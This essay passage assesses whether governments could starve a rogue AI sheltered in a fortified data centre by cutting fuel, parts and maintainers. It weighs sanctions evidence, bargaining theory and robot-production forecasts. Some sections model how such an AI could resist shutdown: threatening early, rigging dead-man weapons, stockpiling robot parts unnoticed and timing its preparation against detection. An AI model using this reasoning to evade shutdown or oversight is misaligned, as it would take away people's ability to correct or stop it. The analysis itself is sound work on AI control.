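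Their cost argument is strongest for the supercomputers that train new models. Running a finished model takes far less computing, as Colgan and colleagues point out, so the sites that could do it are smaller, more numerous and harder to see. The 10-megawatt site would use a hundredth of the power of a 1-gigawatt cluster and would presumably be much cheaper to bury. After Iran's strikes on Amazon, the Emirati officials began to consider mountain sites for only their most sensitive computing. This is a single case based on unnamed sources, but it suggests that attacks encourage hardening where it is affordable.

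A state that expects sabotage would also have good reason to hide its supply routes, store more fuel and choose a crew who would be hard to turn against it. These measures would lengthen breakdown time if the AI later took over. Expecting sabotage would also make the state slower to listen to warnings from abroad, because a rival government that urged it to switch off a rogue AI would be asking for the same shutdown it had been threatening to cause.

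### Holding on

The largest body of evidence on whether governments can get their way by withholding supplies comes from economic sanctions. In the second edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott collected 115 cases from 1914 to 1990. They scored each case from one to four on how far the target had done what the sanctioning country wanted, and on the same scale for how much the sanctions had contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted nine or more as a success. Forty cases, about a third, succeeded. The 2007 third edition covered many more cases and again found that about a third had succeeded.

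In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five, or about 4 percent of the 115 cases. He attributed 18 of the others to the use of force and found that in eight the target had never made the concession. Six were trade disputes of a kind he didn't count as sanctions, and three were unclear.

Much of this dispute is over what sanctions are supposed to do. Pape wanted to know whether they could replace war, so he excluded any case that had a better explanation, such as an invasion. Hufbauer and colleagues counted sanctions that helped alongside force or covert action. Elliott replied to Pape that sanctions often work with other kinds of pressure, and that leaving out those cases makes sanctions look less useful than they are.

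A government besieging a bunker would also have soldiers at the gate, so the higher figure is more relevant. But Hufbauer and colleagues also found that sanctions did much better when the aim was modest, succeeding about half the time in the 2007 edition. Demanding that an AI shut itself down is about as extreme an aim as there could be.

Neither figure measures the odds that a siege would succeed, because sanctions have to change a government's mind and a siege can work just by letting the machines stop. A country under sanctions can buy from somebody else (Hufbauer and colleagues call a country that rescues the target a "black knight"), make substitutes at home or pass the hardship on to its people. Pape's starkest example was Iraq, which lost nearly half of its national income to sanctions after it invaded Kuwait in 1990 and still didn't leave until an army drove it out. A bunker has no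 farms or factories to fall back on, and if it runs out of a particular valve, it can't pass the shortage on to anyone.

A siege has to be much tighter than sanctions. Sanctions that stopped 95 percent of a country's trade would be among the harshest ever, but a siege that stopped 95 percent of the 10-megawatt site's normal fuel would still let in about 97,000 litres a month. If the AI cut its load to 100 kilowatts, one of the site's big generators would burn around 65 litres an hour, or 47,000 litres a month, about half of what got through. A single lorry carrying 30,000 litres would run that generator for 19 days.

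Several governments might have to maintain the cutoff together. If six countries could each supply the site, and each had a 95 percent chance of maintaining the cutoff in any given year, the chance that all six would do so for one year is 0.95^6, or about 74 percent. Over five years it falls to 0.95^30, or about 21 percent. This calculation assumes that the countries decide independently, which they wouldn't. Fear of the AI might keep them together, but one defection might also lead to others. The AI could try to win over any wavering government by offering new medicines or weapons that no ordinary target of sanctions could match.

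One powerful protector could break the siege. When the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin in June 1948, the Americans and British flew in food and coal for nearly a year, until the Soviets lifted the blockade. Soviet forces could have shot at the planes, but that might have started a war. A government that wanted to keep its bunker running could likewise send in supplies under its own flag, so that outsiders would have to let them through or risk a war.

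### Bargaining with an AI that is running out

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between deterring an opponent from doing something and compelling it to do something, which he thought was usually harder. A threat meant to compel also has to come with an assurance that the harm will stop if the opponent complies, because otherwise the opponent has no reason to comply.

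In one way a cutoff is the sort of threat that Schelling favoured. Once it is in place, the people outside don't have to decide again to hurt anybody. They only have to keep refusing supplies, and it is up to the AI to give way before it runs down. But the AI also needs some assurance that it will be better off if it complies. That is hard to give if people are demanding that it shut down for good, because it would end up shut down whether it complied or not.

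Let *s* be the AI's chance of surviving, in a form it cares about, if it waits or gives in, and let *q* be its chance if it attacks or threatens to do serious harm. An AI that cared only about surviving would attack whenever *q* was greater than *s*. When starvation is certain, *s* is zero, so it would attack even with a 1 percent chance of breaking the siege. If outsiders could convincingly offer it a 30 percent chance of carrying on, it would attack only if its odds were better than that. So making starvation more certain makes the AI more dangerous, as long as it still has some way to hurt people.

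Its ability to hurt them would probably shrink as the siege went on, since an AI reduced to 100 chips can do less than one with 10,000. If it expected to need a threat, it would do best to make it early. The governments outside could foresee this and might storm or bomb the site before the AI acted, and the AI could predict that too. Schelling called this spiral the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in which two sides that would both rather not fight may each strike first because they expect the other to. Governments that had chosen a cutoff as a gentler alternative to bombing might then bomb the site anyway.

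How bad this gets depends on what the AI can reach from inside the site. If it has no weapons, allies or outside connections, it can threaten only its crew, and *q* is close to zero. That is a strong reason to cut the site's communications at the same time as its fuel, and cutting one site's communications is a much smaller job than shutting down the internet. But the AI might have prepared a weapon that goes off unless it receives a regular signal, in which case cutting communications would trigger it.

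Nobody could negotiate without a line of communication to the AI either. In the second half of the RAND exercise the AI was silent, and the players decided they needed to better understand a rogue AI's motives before they could communicate with it. They couldn't have made it a tempting offer without knowing what it wanted.

Governments could instead try to raise *s* by trading fuel for disarmament and inspections, but neither side would have much reason to trust the other. Once the weapons were gone, the governments could switch the AI off anyway, and inspectors couldn't stop them. The AI might use the time it had bought to finish its robots, though inspectors could catch it cheating.

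Schelling's remedy for distrust was to break a big bargain into many small ones, so that neither side has much to gain from cheating on the next. For the 10-megawatt site, that could mean delivering three days of diesel at a time, about 194,000 litres or six or seven lorry loads. Each delivery would show that the offer still stood, and governments could stop at any point without having staked everything on one decision. But rationing would work only if the tanks were nearly empty to begin with, so it should start when the site opens. Armies prefer to keep the tanks full, because a base with three days of fuel is vulnerable to an ordinary enemy.

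## How soon robots could do the work

The fourth premise is that robots can't take over the maintainers' work before the site breaks down. In their Asterisk conversation, Cotra and Lee argued about a harder milestone, self-sufficient AI, which could keep itself running and growing if every human died. Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years, and had written in January 2026 that it might come within five. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median was fifty years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 percent.

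A sheltered AI could survive a cutoff with much less, because it could run on its stock of chips for as long as robots kept the site working. The reasons behind the two forecasts therefore matter more here than the dates, because some apply to ten robots in a bunker and others only to millions of robots around the world.

### Minds or hands

Cotra and Lee agree that robots with arms and legs already exist but aren't very useful yet. Cotra leans towards blaming the AI that controls them, as she does for the slow progress of self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots much more useful, and factories would already be making more of them. She expects physical skills to improve at about the same time as each other, as coding, conversation and essay writing did because developers trained AI on a very broad range of text. Google DeepMind has shown robots coping with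 small disturbances around them, and Cotra would push her forecast later if that technology stopped improving.

Lee puts more of the blame on the body, especially the hand, which has many touch sensors and moves very precisely. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is mostly physics, he said, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. Collier, the interviewer, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so they lack the data to train a robot's touch. Others reply that robots needn't copy people. Self-driving cars make up for the limits of their cameras with radar and with lidar, which measures distance using laser light, and a robot's hand could perhaps combine pressure sensors with infrared.

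The disagreement is narrower than the forecasts suggest. According to Cotra, Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the mental abilities needed within ten years. He also granted that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines, for instance by giving them bigger knobs. That would take a very long time, but a bunker has far fewer machines, and its owner could choose pumps with large handles and servers that slide out on rails. An AI that took over a site built for human hands would have to get such changes made before the cutoff, or persuade the crew to make them afterwards.

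### Wear and repair

Lee's other objection is that robots wear out. He described a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. If a robot has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out, it won't make economic sense however good its hands are. Lee accepts that the cost of making robots will fall fairly predictably once factories produce them in quantity, but he thinks it is much harder to predict when they will become durable.

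This is a strong objection to a robot economy but a weak one to a robot crew, as Lee partly recognised. He said that if a thousand bodies were enough, an AI could get by with robots that broke down once a week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. The 10-megawatt site needs far fewer than a thousand. If ten robots replaced the ten people assumed to be on duty around the clock, and each failed after a week's work, there would be 520 breakdowns a year. An AI that knew which motor usually failed could store a year's supply of 520 in a fairly small room. But the remaining robots would have to fit the new motors, and Lee doubts they can do such delicate work.

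### Robots on sale in 2026

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even if they weren't amazing, would be a sign that he was wrong. The number did rise rapidly in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments in the first half of the year at more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. The firm's count for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, according to IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Estimates for 2025 range from the research firm Omdia's figure of about 13,000, reported by Fortune (2026), to the 16,000 in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*.

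AgiBot, the Shanghai company that ships the most humanoids, had made 5,000 by the end of 2025. Liao reports in *China's humanoid robot market forms three-player structure at scaling inflection point* that it doubled that total within three months. By September it had made 20,000, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

AgiBot's revenue in the first half of the year was close to $300 million, and it shipped 9,700 robots. That is at most about $31,000 per robot, and probably less, since some of the revenue presumably came from other products and services. The average includes small models for shows, so a robot strong enough to lift a pump might cost more. Still, at that price the besieged AI could treat its robots as disposable. Replacing all 520 broken robots would cost about $16 million a year, less than half the cost of paying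 40 staff a million dollars each.

Most of the robots don't do the sort of work a data centre needs. Counterpoint found that more than 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, and another 19 percent to service jobs such as guiding visitors. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent, or roughly 4,000 robots between them. Counterpoint had earlier forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72 percent of new humanoids in 2027, which would require a very fast shift into industry. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a different count of about 19,100 for the same six months and puts more than 70 percent of them in "industrial and commercial" use. The two breakdowns may be compatible if "commercial" includes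 robots that companies rent out for performances.

Shipments are also weak evidence of durability, which is what Lee most wanted to see. IT Home reports that Counterpoint still describes factory and warehouse projects as proofs of concept. Shops that need robots to work around the clock also expose weaknesses that laboratory tests miss. AgiBot itself told Global Times that mass production and long-term maintenance are separate challenges from building a prototype. None of these reports gives a failure rate. Engineers know roughly how many hours a diesel generator runs between breakdowns, but without a similar figure for humanoids at work, it is hard to tell whether Lee's example of a week is pessimistic or generous. The numbers and prices for 2026 count against Lee's forecast, but they don't undermine his argument about repairs.

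Lee also expects companies to prefer simpler machines to humanoids for most jobs, because a robot bolted to a factory floor can do 90 percent of a task more cheaply if a person brings it the parts. Toyota's plans fit this fairly well. La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the company might need about 400,000 robots from 2028 but that most would be conventional industrial machines. Some other news reports described all 400,000 as humanoids. Toyota hasn't approved a budget for the robots.

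### From coached workers to robot factories

Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend if robots as capable as people existed and production was doubling every year. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) explores how such a trend might go. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI and calls the work a rough research note. Forethought expects physical work to speed up later and more slowly than thinking work, partly because data on physical tasks is expensive to collect and partly because factories take longer to build than AI systems take to train.

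In the first of the note's three stages, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phones and telling them what to do next. Forethought estimates that better-performing workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and people moving from office jobs to manual ones would double it again. Together, these would raise output twelvefold, which Forethought rounds to about tenfold. This stage ends when people can't work any more efficiently.

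The second stage begins as robots replace the human workers. A network of factories can make the parts for the machines that make more machines, so no single robot has to copy itself. Growth then depends on how long the network takes to double. In the third stage, very small machines do the building, because small things are generally quicker to make. Forethought uses animals to estimate a limit on how fast such machines could multiply. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days under ideal conditions, and rats in about six weeks.

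For the second stage, Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways. One compares what factories produce in a year with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturing produced goods worth about half as much as its buildings and machines, so it would take about two years to replace them all if it made nothing else. Forethought thinks highly capable AI could make the factories two to four times as productive, which cuts the estimate to about a year or less.

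The other method asks how long a robot would take to earn its own price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night could do three times the hours, and Forethought doubles the result again because AI would control the robot as well as the most productive workers control their own bodies:

$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year

At that rate, a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that fast would mean building new factories in weeks, so Forethought lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. It then shortens the estimate to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price. Forethought concludes in the main text that the first doubling would take something like a year, but writes "a few years" in the appendix.

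Both methods assume robots that can do everything a person can, which Lee disputes. They also measure in money, though a dollar's worth of furniture can't replace a dollar's worth of lithography machine. Growth so far has been slower than Forethought's estimate. The world's stock of robots of all kinds most recently took six years to double, although products in high demand, such as solar panels and smartphones, have doubled every two years.

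These doubling times explain much of the gap between the two forecasts. Counterpoint's counts add up to about 54,000 humanoids since the start of 2025. Reaching, say, 30 million, in line with Cotra's guess at how many people today's AI needs, would take just over nine doublings. That is about nine years if each doubling takes one year, and 55 if each takes six. Forethought also expects growth to accelerate as robots get cheaper. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, reaching 30 million would take about five years in the fast case and 32 in the slow one. Cotra's ten years and Lee's median of fifty both fall within the full range of five to 55 years. But these estimates only count from when there are robots worth copying, and Lee doesn't think today's humanoids are.

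### Converting car factories

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project and wrote *AI 2027*, expects a much faster start. In September 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that superintelligent AI could learn to operate robots very quickly, and that the bottleneck would be making enough of them. Carmakers already produce millions of vehicles a year, and he thinks robots need similar parts and materials. A wealthy company with superintelligent AI could buy or partner with car factories and convert them to make robots, as governments converted civilian factories in wartime. Meanwhile, the AI could coach unskilled people through construction work by phone.

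In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd estimates how many robots the world's car factories could make. They produce about 90 million cars a year at around 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in total. If a robot weighs 80 kilograms and half of that capacity by weight carries over, they could make about 840 million robots a year. In the version published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he concludes that production could reach a billion robots within five years once the technology is good enough, though it could take much longer. He adds that today's robots aren't nearly capable enough. Converting capacity by weight is also optimistic, because robots need parts that cars don't, such as hands.

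In a comment on *How quickly could robots scale up?* on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo wrote that combat aircraft production in the Second World War grew about tenfold in one or two years early on and then roughly doubled each year. He would expect similar growth in humanoid robot production if people treated the robots as the key to winning a war, even without help from superintelligent AI. Two years of tenfold growth would raise output from about 50,000 robots a year to 5 million.

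Lee expects humanoids to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the abilities of a person to hundreds of millions of affordable, repairable machines. He bases this on robots he has reported on. Six years before the Asterisk interview, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that carry lunch at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he wrote they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He couldn't say exactly why, though he suspected a mixture of repair work, reliability and thin profits. About ten years ago, the self-driving taxi company Waymo had software that handled 99 percent of cases correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long the rest would take. Its cars now work, but it still needs years to build enough of them and get permission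 to run them.

Some of these delays would shrink in the emergency that Kokotajlo imagines. A government that badly wanted robots could overlook thin profits and hurry the permits. The years Waymo spent on its last 1 percent are harder to dismiss, because a lack of money or official approval didn't cause them. A factory can mass-produce a product only after someone has a working design. Even then, as Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* points out, workers in factories would have to make each robot, so output would lag behind any sudden jump in ability.

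A besieged AI couldn't convert car factories to make robots, because the factories would be outside its walls. Conversion would help only if it happened before the cutoff or if allies kept working for the AI elsewhere. It would still matter a great deal, because if robot factories were common, it would be easy to stock a bunker with a robot crew without the order seeming unusual.

### Knowledge nobody has written down

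Robots physically capable of any task would still need to know how to do it. Lee thinks this is especially hard in chip making, where he fears that losing the industry's workers could stop production for decades. He described thousands of people in Taiwan who each know, for example, the settings one particular machine needs to avoid a certain problem. He suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work and keep people mainly for when a machine goes wrong. If so, the remaining jobs are the hardest to teach a robot. He also doubted that the factories would run dramatically faster without people, which would weaken the motive to replace them.

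Cotra and Collier thought companies had a strong motive to automate. Cotra said AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, so anything that made it easier to open new factories would be very profitable. Collier added that the lack of trained staff keeps coming up in discussions about building chip factories in America. Lee agreed that companies would keep pushing to automate.

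Toyota is an early example of a firm trying to capture this kind of skill. Ekonomim's *Dünya devinin fabrikalarında 400 bin robot insanlarla birlikte çalışacak*, drawing on Nikkei Asia, describes a wheeled robot called ELEY with two-fingered hands. Workers wear devices shaped like the robot's fingers and repeat a task until the robot can copy it. In one test, the robot folded T-shirts 1,500 times over two weeks and could then do it with almost no mistakes. Toyota, which has about 18,000 master craftsmen, also wants its robots to pass skills on to new employees.

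This supports Cotra's claim that firms will transfer unwritten knowledge to machines for their own reasons, but it is much weaker evidence about chipmaking. A robot can fold a T-shirt 1,500 times in a fortnight, but a rare fault in a lithography machine might turn up once a year, and each failed repair could be expensive. A besieged AI with no chip factory would have nothing to practise on.

### Machines that grow

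A superintelligent AI might also become self-sufficient without robots, by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves. The two forecasts differ partly because Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly an AI much cleverer than people could discover radically new technology.

Lee accepts that biology can do things that steel and plastic can't. Aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways, he said, but engineers are nowhere near building a bird that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a real one. Human hands may keep a similar advantage, since a cut finger heals. He sees this as a reason to expect delay, because matching the hand might need an entirely different kind of technology. Cotra thinks an AI would look to biology first because living things are so efficient.

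Living things show that fast copying is possible. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that grass doubles every few weeks and algae every few hours, and he treats those rates as an upper limit on how fast a robot economy could grow. These examples don't show how long it would take to invent machines that copy themselves as quickly. This route is a problem for the fourth premise mainly because robot shipments would give no warning of it. If it worked, an AI could go from needing millions of people to needing none without humanoids ever becoming common. But a bunker built for computers would probably lack the necessary laboratory unless somebody had added one before the cutoff.

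### The site first, the supply chain later

Without such a breakthrough, the work at one site looks much easier to automate than the work of making chips and robots. The site needs perhaps ten robots working at a time. Its machines are all in one place, and its owner can choose ones that suit robots. States might prefer a robot crew, since a foreign intelligence agency can't bribe robots, though hackers could still compromise them.

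Swapping servers is probably the first job robots could take over completely. A site with 10,000 chips, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers that could be almost identical, and robots could practise on any that the AI had switched off. Reseating a cable (unplugging it and pushing it back in to restore a bad connection) is harder. The job comes up often enough for robots to practise it, but the connectors are small and close together, so it needs the careful touch that Lee thinks robots lack. Servicing pumps is probably the hardest. The site has only a few of them, a leak may be out of sight, and a mistake could cut off the cooling for every computer.

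Robots would probably learn to repair pumps, generators and switchgear last, and failures of those parts are the most likely to end a long siege. The AI has more spare servers than any other part, and it can often send data around a failed cable. A robot crew that could only swap servers would therefore add little to the time the AI could last without human maintainers. The owner could simplify the harder jobs, for example by using pumps that can be replaced as complete units, so that a robot would only have to shut two valves, unbolt the old pump and wheel in a spare. Somebody would have to plan this long before a cutoff, though, and it wouldn't help with unforeseen failures.

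The AI might not need robots for those repairs if it kept a few people to do them. Forethought's first stage requires smarter AI but not better robots, so it will probably come before robots can do everything. An AI that could talk a willing novice through rebuilding a fuel injector would still need the novice, but it would have less trouble replacing its mechanics than the occupiers of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant had replacing reactor operators. A walkout by the mechanics could therefore fail well before humanoid robots are any good at repairs.

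Robot production will probably be automated sooner than chip production. Counterpoint reports that AgiBot's factory robots already work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and that Tesla and the American start-up Figure AI plan to use robots to help build robots. Yet every robot contains chips, so a robot factory without workers would still depend on the people in chip factories. Those people would be among the last for AI to replace, because much of what they know isn't in a manual. Even if Cotra is right about ten years, an AI cut off in the next few years would most likely be unable to make a chip, but it is much less certain that it would be unable to mend a pump.

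## The race between breakdown and self-sufficiency

Robots could probably mend pumps long before they could make chips, so each kind of work has its own race between breakdown time and replacement time. The AI has to win all of these races to survive.

They also need patience. If *B* is the breakdown time for some kind of work, *R* the replacement time and *H* how long the cutoff holds, the lever works if, for at least one kind of work:

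*B* < *R* and *B* ≤ *H*

The second condition can make people lose some races they would otherwise win. For chips, *R* is very long, but a site that had shed most of its load might not run short of them for six years or more, and governments relying on that race would have to maintain the blockade for that long. A siege is far more likely to succeed through the failure of pumps, switchgear and generators, provided robots can't yet repair them.

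### How one clock affects the other

As the AI prepares, its stores last longer and its robots get closer to being ready. Suppose a site has two months of stores and its robots are 24 months from being ready, a gap of 22 months. If the AI adds one month of stores each month while its robots get a month closer, the gap shrinks by two months every month. After 11 months, the stores would last 13 months and the robots would be 13 months away, so people would no longer have this lever.

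Load shedding is more complicated, because the AI saves fuel by switching off the computers it thinks with. Suppose that at full power the site has 12 months of fuel and the AI needs 24 months to get its robots ready. Six of those months go to thinking, such as designing tools and training the software that controls the robots, and 18 go to physical work that extra chips can't speed up. The fuel therefore runs out a year too early. At quarter power, the fuel lasts 48 months. The thinking takes 24 months and the physical work still takes 18, so the AI finishes in 42 months, with six months of fuel left.

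If the proportions are reversed, with 18 months of thinking and six of physical work, the job takes 78 months at a quarter of full power, but the fuel still lasts only 48. No other power setting would let the AI finish in time, because a tank of diesel powers a roughly fixed number of calculations however slowly the AI runs them. Load shedding can work only if the fuel would have covered all the thinking at full power.

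If Cotra is right that robots mostly lack good enough AI to control them, a besieged AI would need to keep most of its computers running. If Lee is right that the problem is mostly the robots' bodies and wear, it could run on very little power while it worked on the hardware. Either way, it would do better to finish its thinking before the cutoff. The example also makes the AI's position look stronger than it would be, because it ignores ventilation, worn-out generators and fuel that goes bad.

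A blockade would speed up breakdown and slow the AI's progress toward self-sufficiency, because the lorries that bring diesel also bring motors, batteries and circuit boards for robots. A walkout without a blockade would deprive the AI of its mechanics, but the parts would still arrive. How much a blockade slows the AI's progress depends on how many robot parts the site can make itself.

### Closure

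Engineers who study self-replicating machines use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts that a group of machines can make without outside supply. In 1980, a NASA summer study imagined a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself from lunar soil. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of the study, suggests taking the whole factory apart and asking whether it could have made every piece. If it couldn't, it needs outside help to reproduce.

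The test covers matter, energy and information. An AI might do well on information, which the NASA team expected people or computers on Earth to provide, although much of what chip makers know is unwritten. A diesel-powered bunker fails on energy because robots couldn't make diesel inside a mountain with no oil. They would have to build another power source, such as solar panels. For matter, the bunker has only its stores and whatever the robots can strip from idle equipment.

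Freitas and Gilbreath's team also asked whether the factory could make enough of each part, and make it fast enough. Speed matters most in a siege, because a workshop that needs a month to make a pump seal can't keep up if a seal fails every week.

Filling a gap in closure can open new ones. If the factory can't make ball bearings, it needs a machine that makes them, and it must then be able to make that machine's parts too. Suppose each part requires, on average, *r* new parts in the machines that make it. If *r* is one or more, the list never ends. If *r* is less than one, a list that starts with *n* parts ends at *n* ÷ (1 − *r*). A list that starts with 1,000 parts ends at 10,000 when *r* is 0.9 and 100,000 when *r* is 0.99, so a small error in estimating *r* can change the number of parts tenfold. The NASA team thought full closure was possible in principle, because human industry as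 a whole already has it, but said the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper first presented at a space conference in 2015, also counts the tools that make the parts, and concludes that designers would have to standardise parts to keep the list manageable.

Most of the difficulty lies in the last few percent. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had put closure at 90 to 96 percent for particular products. The remainder, which engineers nicknamed "vitamin parts", included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The NASA team calculated that a factory with more than 90 percent closure would have to process 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of product. Full closure would take 45 kilograms if the factory used only 18 chemical elements, and nearly 3,000 if it used the 84 in the team's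 estimate of American industry's needs. A besieged AI would therefore do best with crude machines built from a few common materials, much as Byrnes suggested for a world without people.

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, revisited the idea of a lunar factory, adding 3D printers and better robots. They agree that nearly full closure is vastly easier than full closure, because chip making needs heavy, specialised equipment. In their model, lunar factories make 90 percent of their electronics in the third generation of machines and 100 percent only in the sixth, and Earth sends the rest until then. When they assumed that the Moon would never have its own chip making, the weight of chips launched from Earth grew exponentially along with the factories.

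Metzger and colleagues call their modelling very rough, and their optimism about robots may not transfer to a mountain. The growing bill for imports would transfer, because it follows from arithmetic. A site that doubles its robots doubles its need for any part it can't make. Once a blockade stops the imports, the stock of those parts fixes the largest number of robots the site can have:

largest fleet = robots at the cutoff + sets of missing parts in store

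That limit doesn't account for wear. Repairs draw on the same stock, so a site that used its last set of parts to build one more robot would have nothing left when the next controller failed. Without full closure, a site can last only as long as its stock of the parts it can't make, even if it still has fuel.

The stock of parts might not be large, however. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, sketched a small spacecraft that could copy about 70 percent of its mass with current or near-term technology. It would carry the microchips and other microelectronics for its copies from the start. Nobody has built one, but the approach would suit a bunker. If a robot weighs 80 kilograms and the site can make 70 percent of it, each new robot needs 24 kilograms of stored parts. The parts for 10,000 robots would weigh 240 tonnes, or eight lorry loads.

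### A worked example

The following inputs are all illustrative, and none is a forecast:

- The site starts with 500 robots (illustrative).
- It needs 20,000 to do everything the maintainers did, including building a power supply that doesn't rely on deliveries (illustrative).
- The number of robots doubles every 6 months (illustrative).
- The site can last 18 months after a cutoff (illustrative).

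Growing from 500 to 20,000 robots is a 40-fold increase, or about 5.3 doublings (log₂ 40). At six months per doubling, that takes about 32 months.

If the site has full closure, the robots can keep multiplying during the siege, so the AI needs only 32 − 18 = 14 months of unnoticed preparation. It would have about 2,500 robots at the cutoff, and three more doublings would bring it to 20,000 just as the stores ran out. If the site needs outside parts and hasn't stored any, growth stops at the cutoff, and the AI must do all 32 months of preparation beforehand.

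| Doubling time (illustrative) | Growth needed | Unnoticed preparation with full closure | Unnoticed preparation if parts come from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 32 months | 14 months | 32 months |
| 12 months | 64 months | 46 months | 64 months |

Six months is a short doubling time to assume. Epoch AI estimates that production of humanoids doubled about every six months from 2022 to 2025, but says that pace was probably anomalous because production started from almost nothing. Moreover, people built those robots in ordinary factories. Production of four-legged robots, a more established product, doubled every ten months. The 1980 NASA team assumed that each lunar factory would take a year to build its first copy.

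The doubling time also depends on how the machines divide the work. If each lunar factory builds its own copy, the total doubles every year. If they all work on the next copy together, each new factory starts helping sooner, and the NASA team's formula gives a doubling about every eight months. In the 12-month example, that would cut the growth time needed from 64 months to 44, and the preparation time with full closure from 46 months to 26.

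If the fuel stores last 36 months instead of 18 and the robots double every six months, an AI with full closure no longer needs any preparation, because growth takes only 32 months. An AI that depends on outside parts needs exactly as much preparation as before, although the governments outside might still give up before the fuel runs out.

Early detection matters. If outsiders cut off the site with full closure after eight months of preparation instead of 14, it would have about 1,260 robots at the cutoff and only about 10,000 when its stores ran out, half of what it needed. The 83 days that passed before the Australian government heard about its hacked website would have used up a fifth of the 14 months. A delay that long would be bad but would still leave time to act, as long as the 14 months start when the AI goes rogue. They may start earlier. If the site's owner had already bought 2,500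 robots to save on staff, the AI's preparation would already be done, and even a cutoff on the first day would come too late.

Missing parts are a weaker obstacle than the right-hand column of the table suggests, because the AI could stockpile them. With 2,500 robots at the cutoff and 17,500 sets of missing parts, a site with 70 percent closure could grow as fast as one with 100 percent. At 24 kilograms a set, those parts would weigh 420 tonnes, or 14 lorry loads. If the site drew 10 megawatts from diesel, its 18 months of fuel would take about 1,200 loads. Anyone who watched only the fuel tankers would miss the parts deliveries, which matter just as much. With only 5,000 sets in store, the fleet would stop growing at 7,500 robots, nine or ten months into the siege.

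The robots would also use stored fuel. The assembly robots in Metzger and colleagues' model draw 0.4 kilowatts each, so 2,500 robots would use 1 megawatt and 20,000 would use 8, nearly as much as the whole 10-megawatt site. If the computers kept running at full power, fuel for 18 months would last about 14, by which time the site would have about 13,000 robots. The AI could make up the difference by shutting down some of its computers, but only if most of the remaining work was physical. The calculation leaves out the power for the workshops that make the robots.

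The weakest part of the example is the figure of 20,000 robots. Nobody has worked out how many robots a site would need to replace everything the maintainers provide, and the answer could be ten times lower or a thousand times higher. Each factor of ten adds or removes only about 3.3 doublings, but at the faster rate those take 20 months, which is longer than the 18 months of stores.

### Counting the people that AI needs

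In her conversation with Lee, Cotra asked for a map of the AI industry that would show what people and robots each do at TSMC and at every step of power production. Updating the map every year would also test her forecast, which implies that robots should be taking over more of these tasks within a few years.

Counting current employees would overstate how many people a rogue AI needs. A chip plant employs enough staff to run at full speed, but an AI that wanted only a few hundred chips a year might manage with one production line and a fraction of the workforce. The leverage people would gain by stopping work depends on how many workers the AI needs to keep running for a month, a year or ten years. A site might need 20 people to last a month and millions to last ten years.

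Counting the jobs that still need people costs little and slows nobody down, but firms would have reason to object to publishing the results. Data on which steps in a chip plant still need people would show competitors where the plant was behind. Armies would object more strongly, because a list of the few hundred people who keep a military AI running would be very useful to a rival's spies and assassins. A government could keep the count secret, but then it would be no use to other countries, which would have to act if the AI's owner refused to. Officials could perhaps publish the totals and keep the names and places classified.

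The count also would not, by itself, change how soon the AI's equipment broke down or how soon the AI could maintain it without people. Governments would know how long they had, but somebody would still have to act.

### Watching for robots and stockpiles

Robots are easier to count than skills. Factories still make only tens of thousands of humanoids a year, so a site with 20,000 would be hard to miss. Building them from parts would also leave a trace. Epoch AI estimates that each humanoid contains between 20 and 40 reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. World production of the scarcest types of precision reducer would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if none went to other uses. Building 19,500 robots would take about 4 percent of that output, and suppliers would probably remember an order that large.

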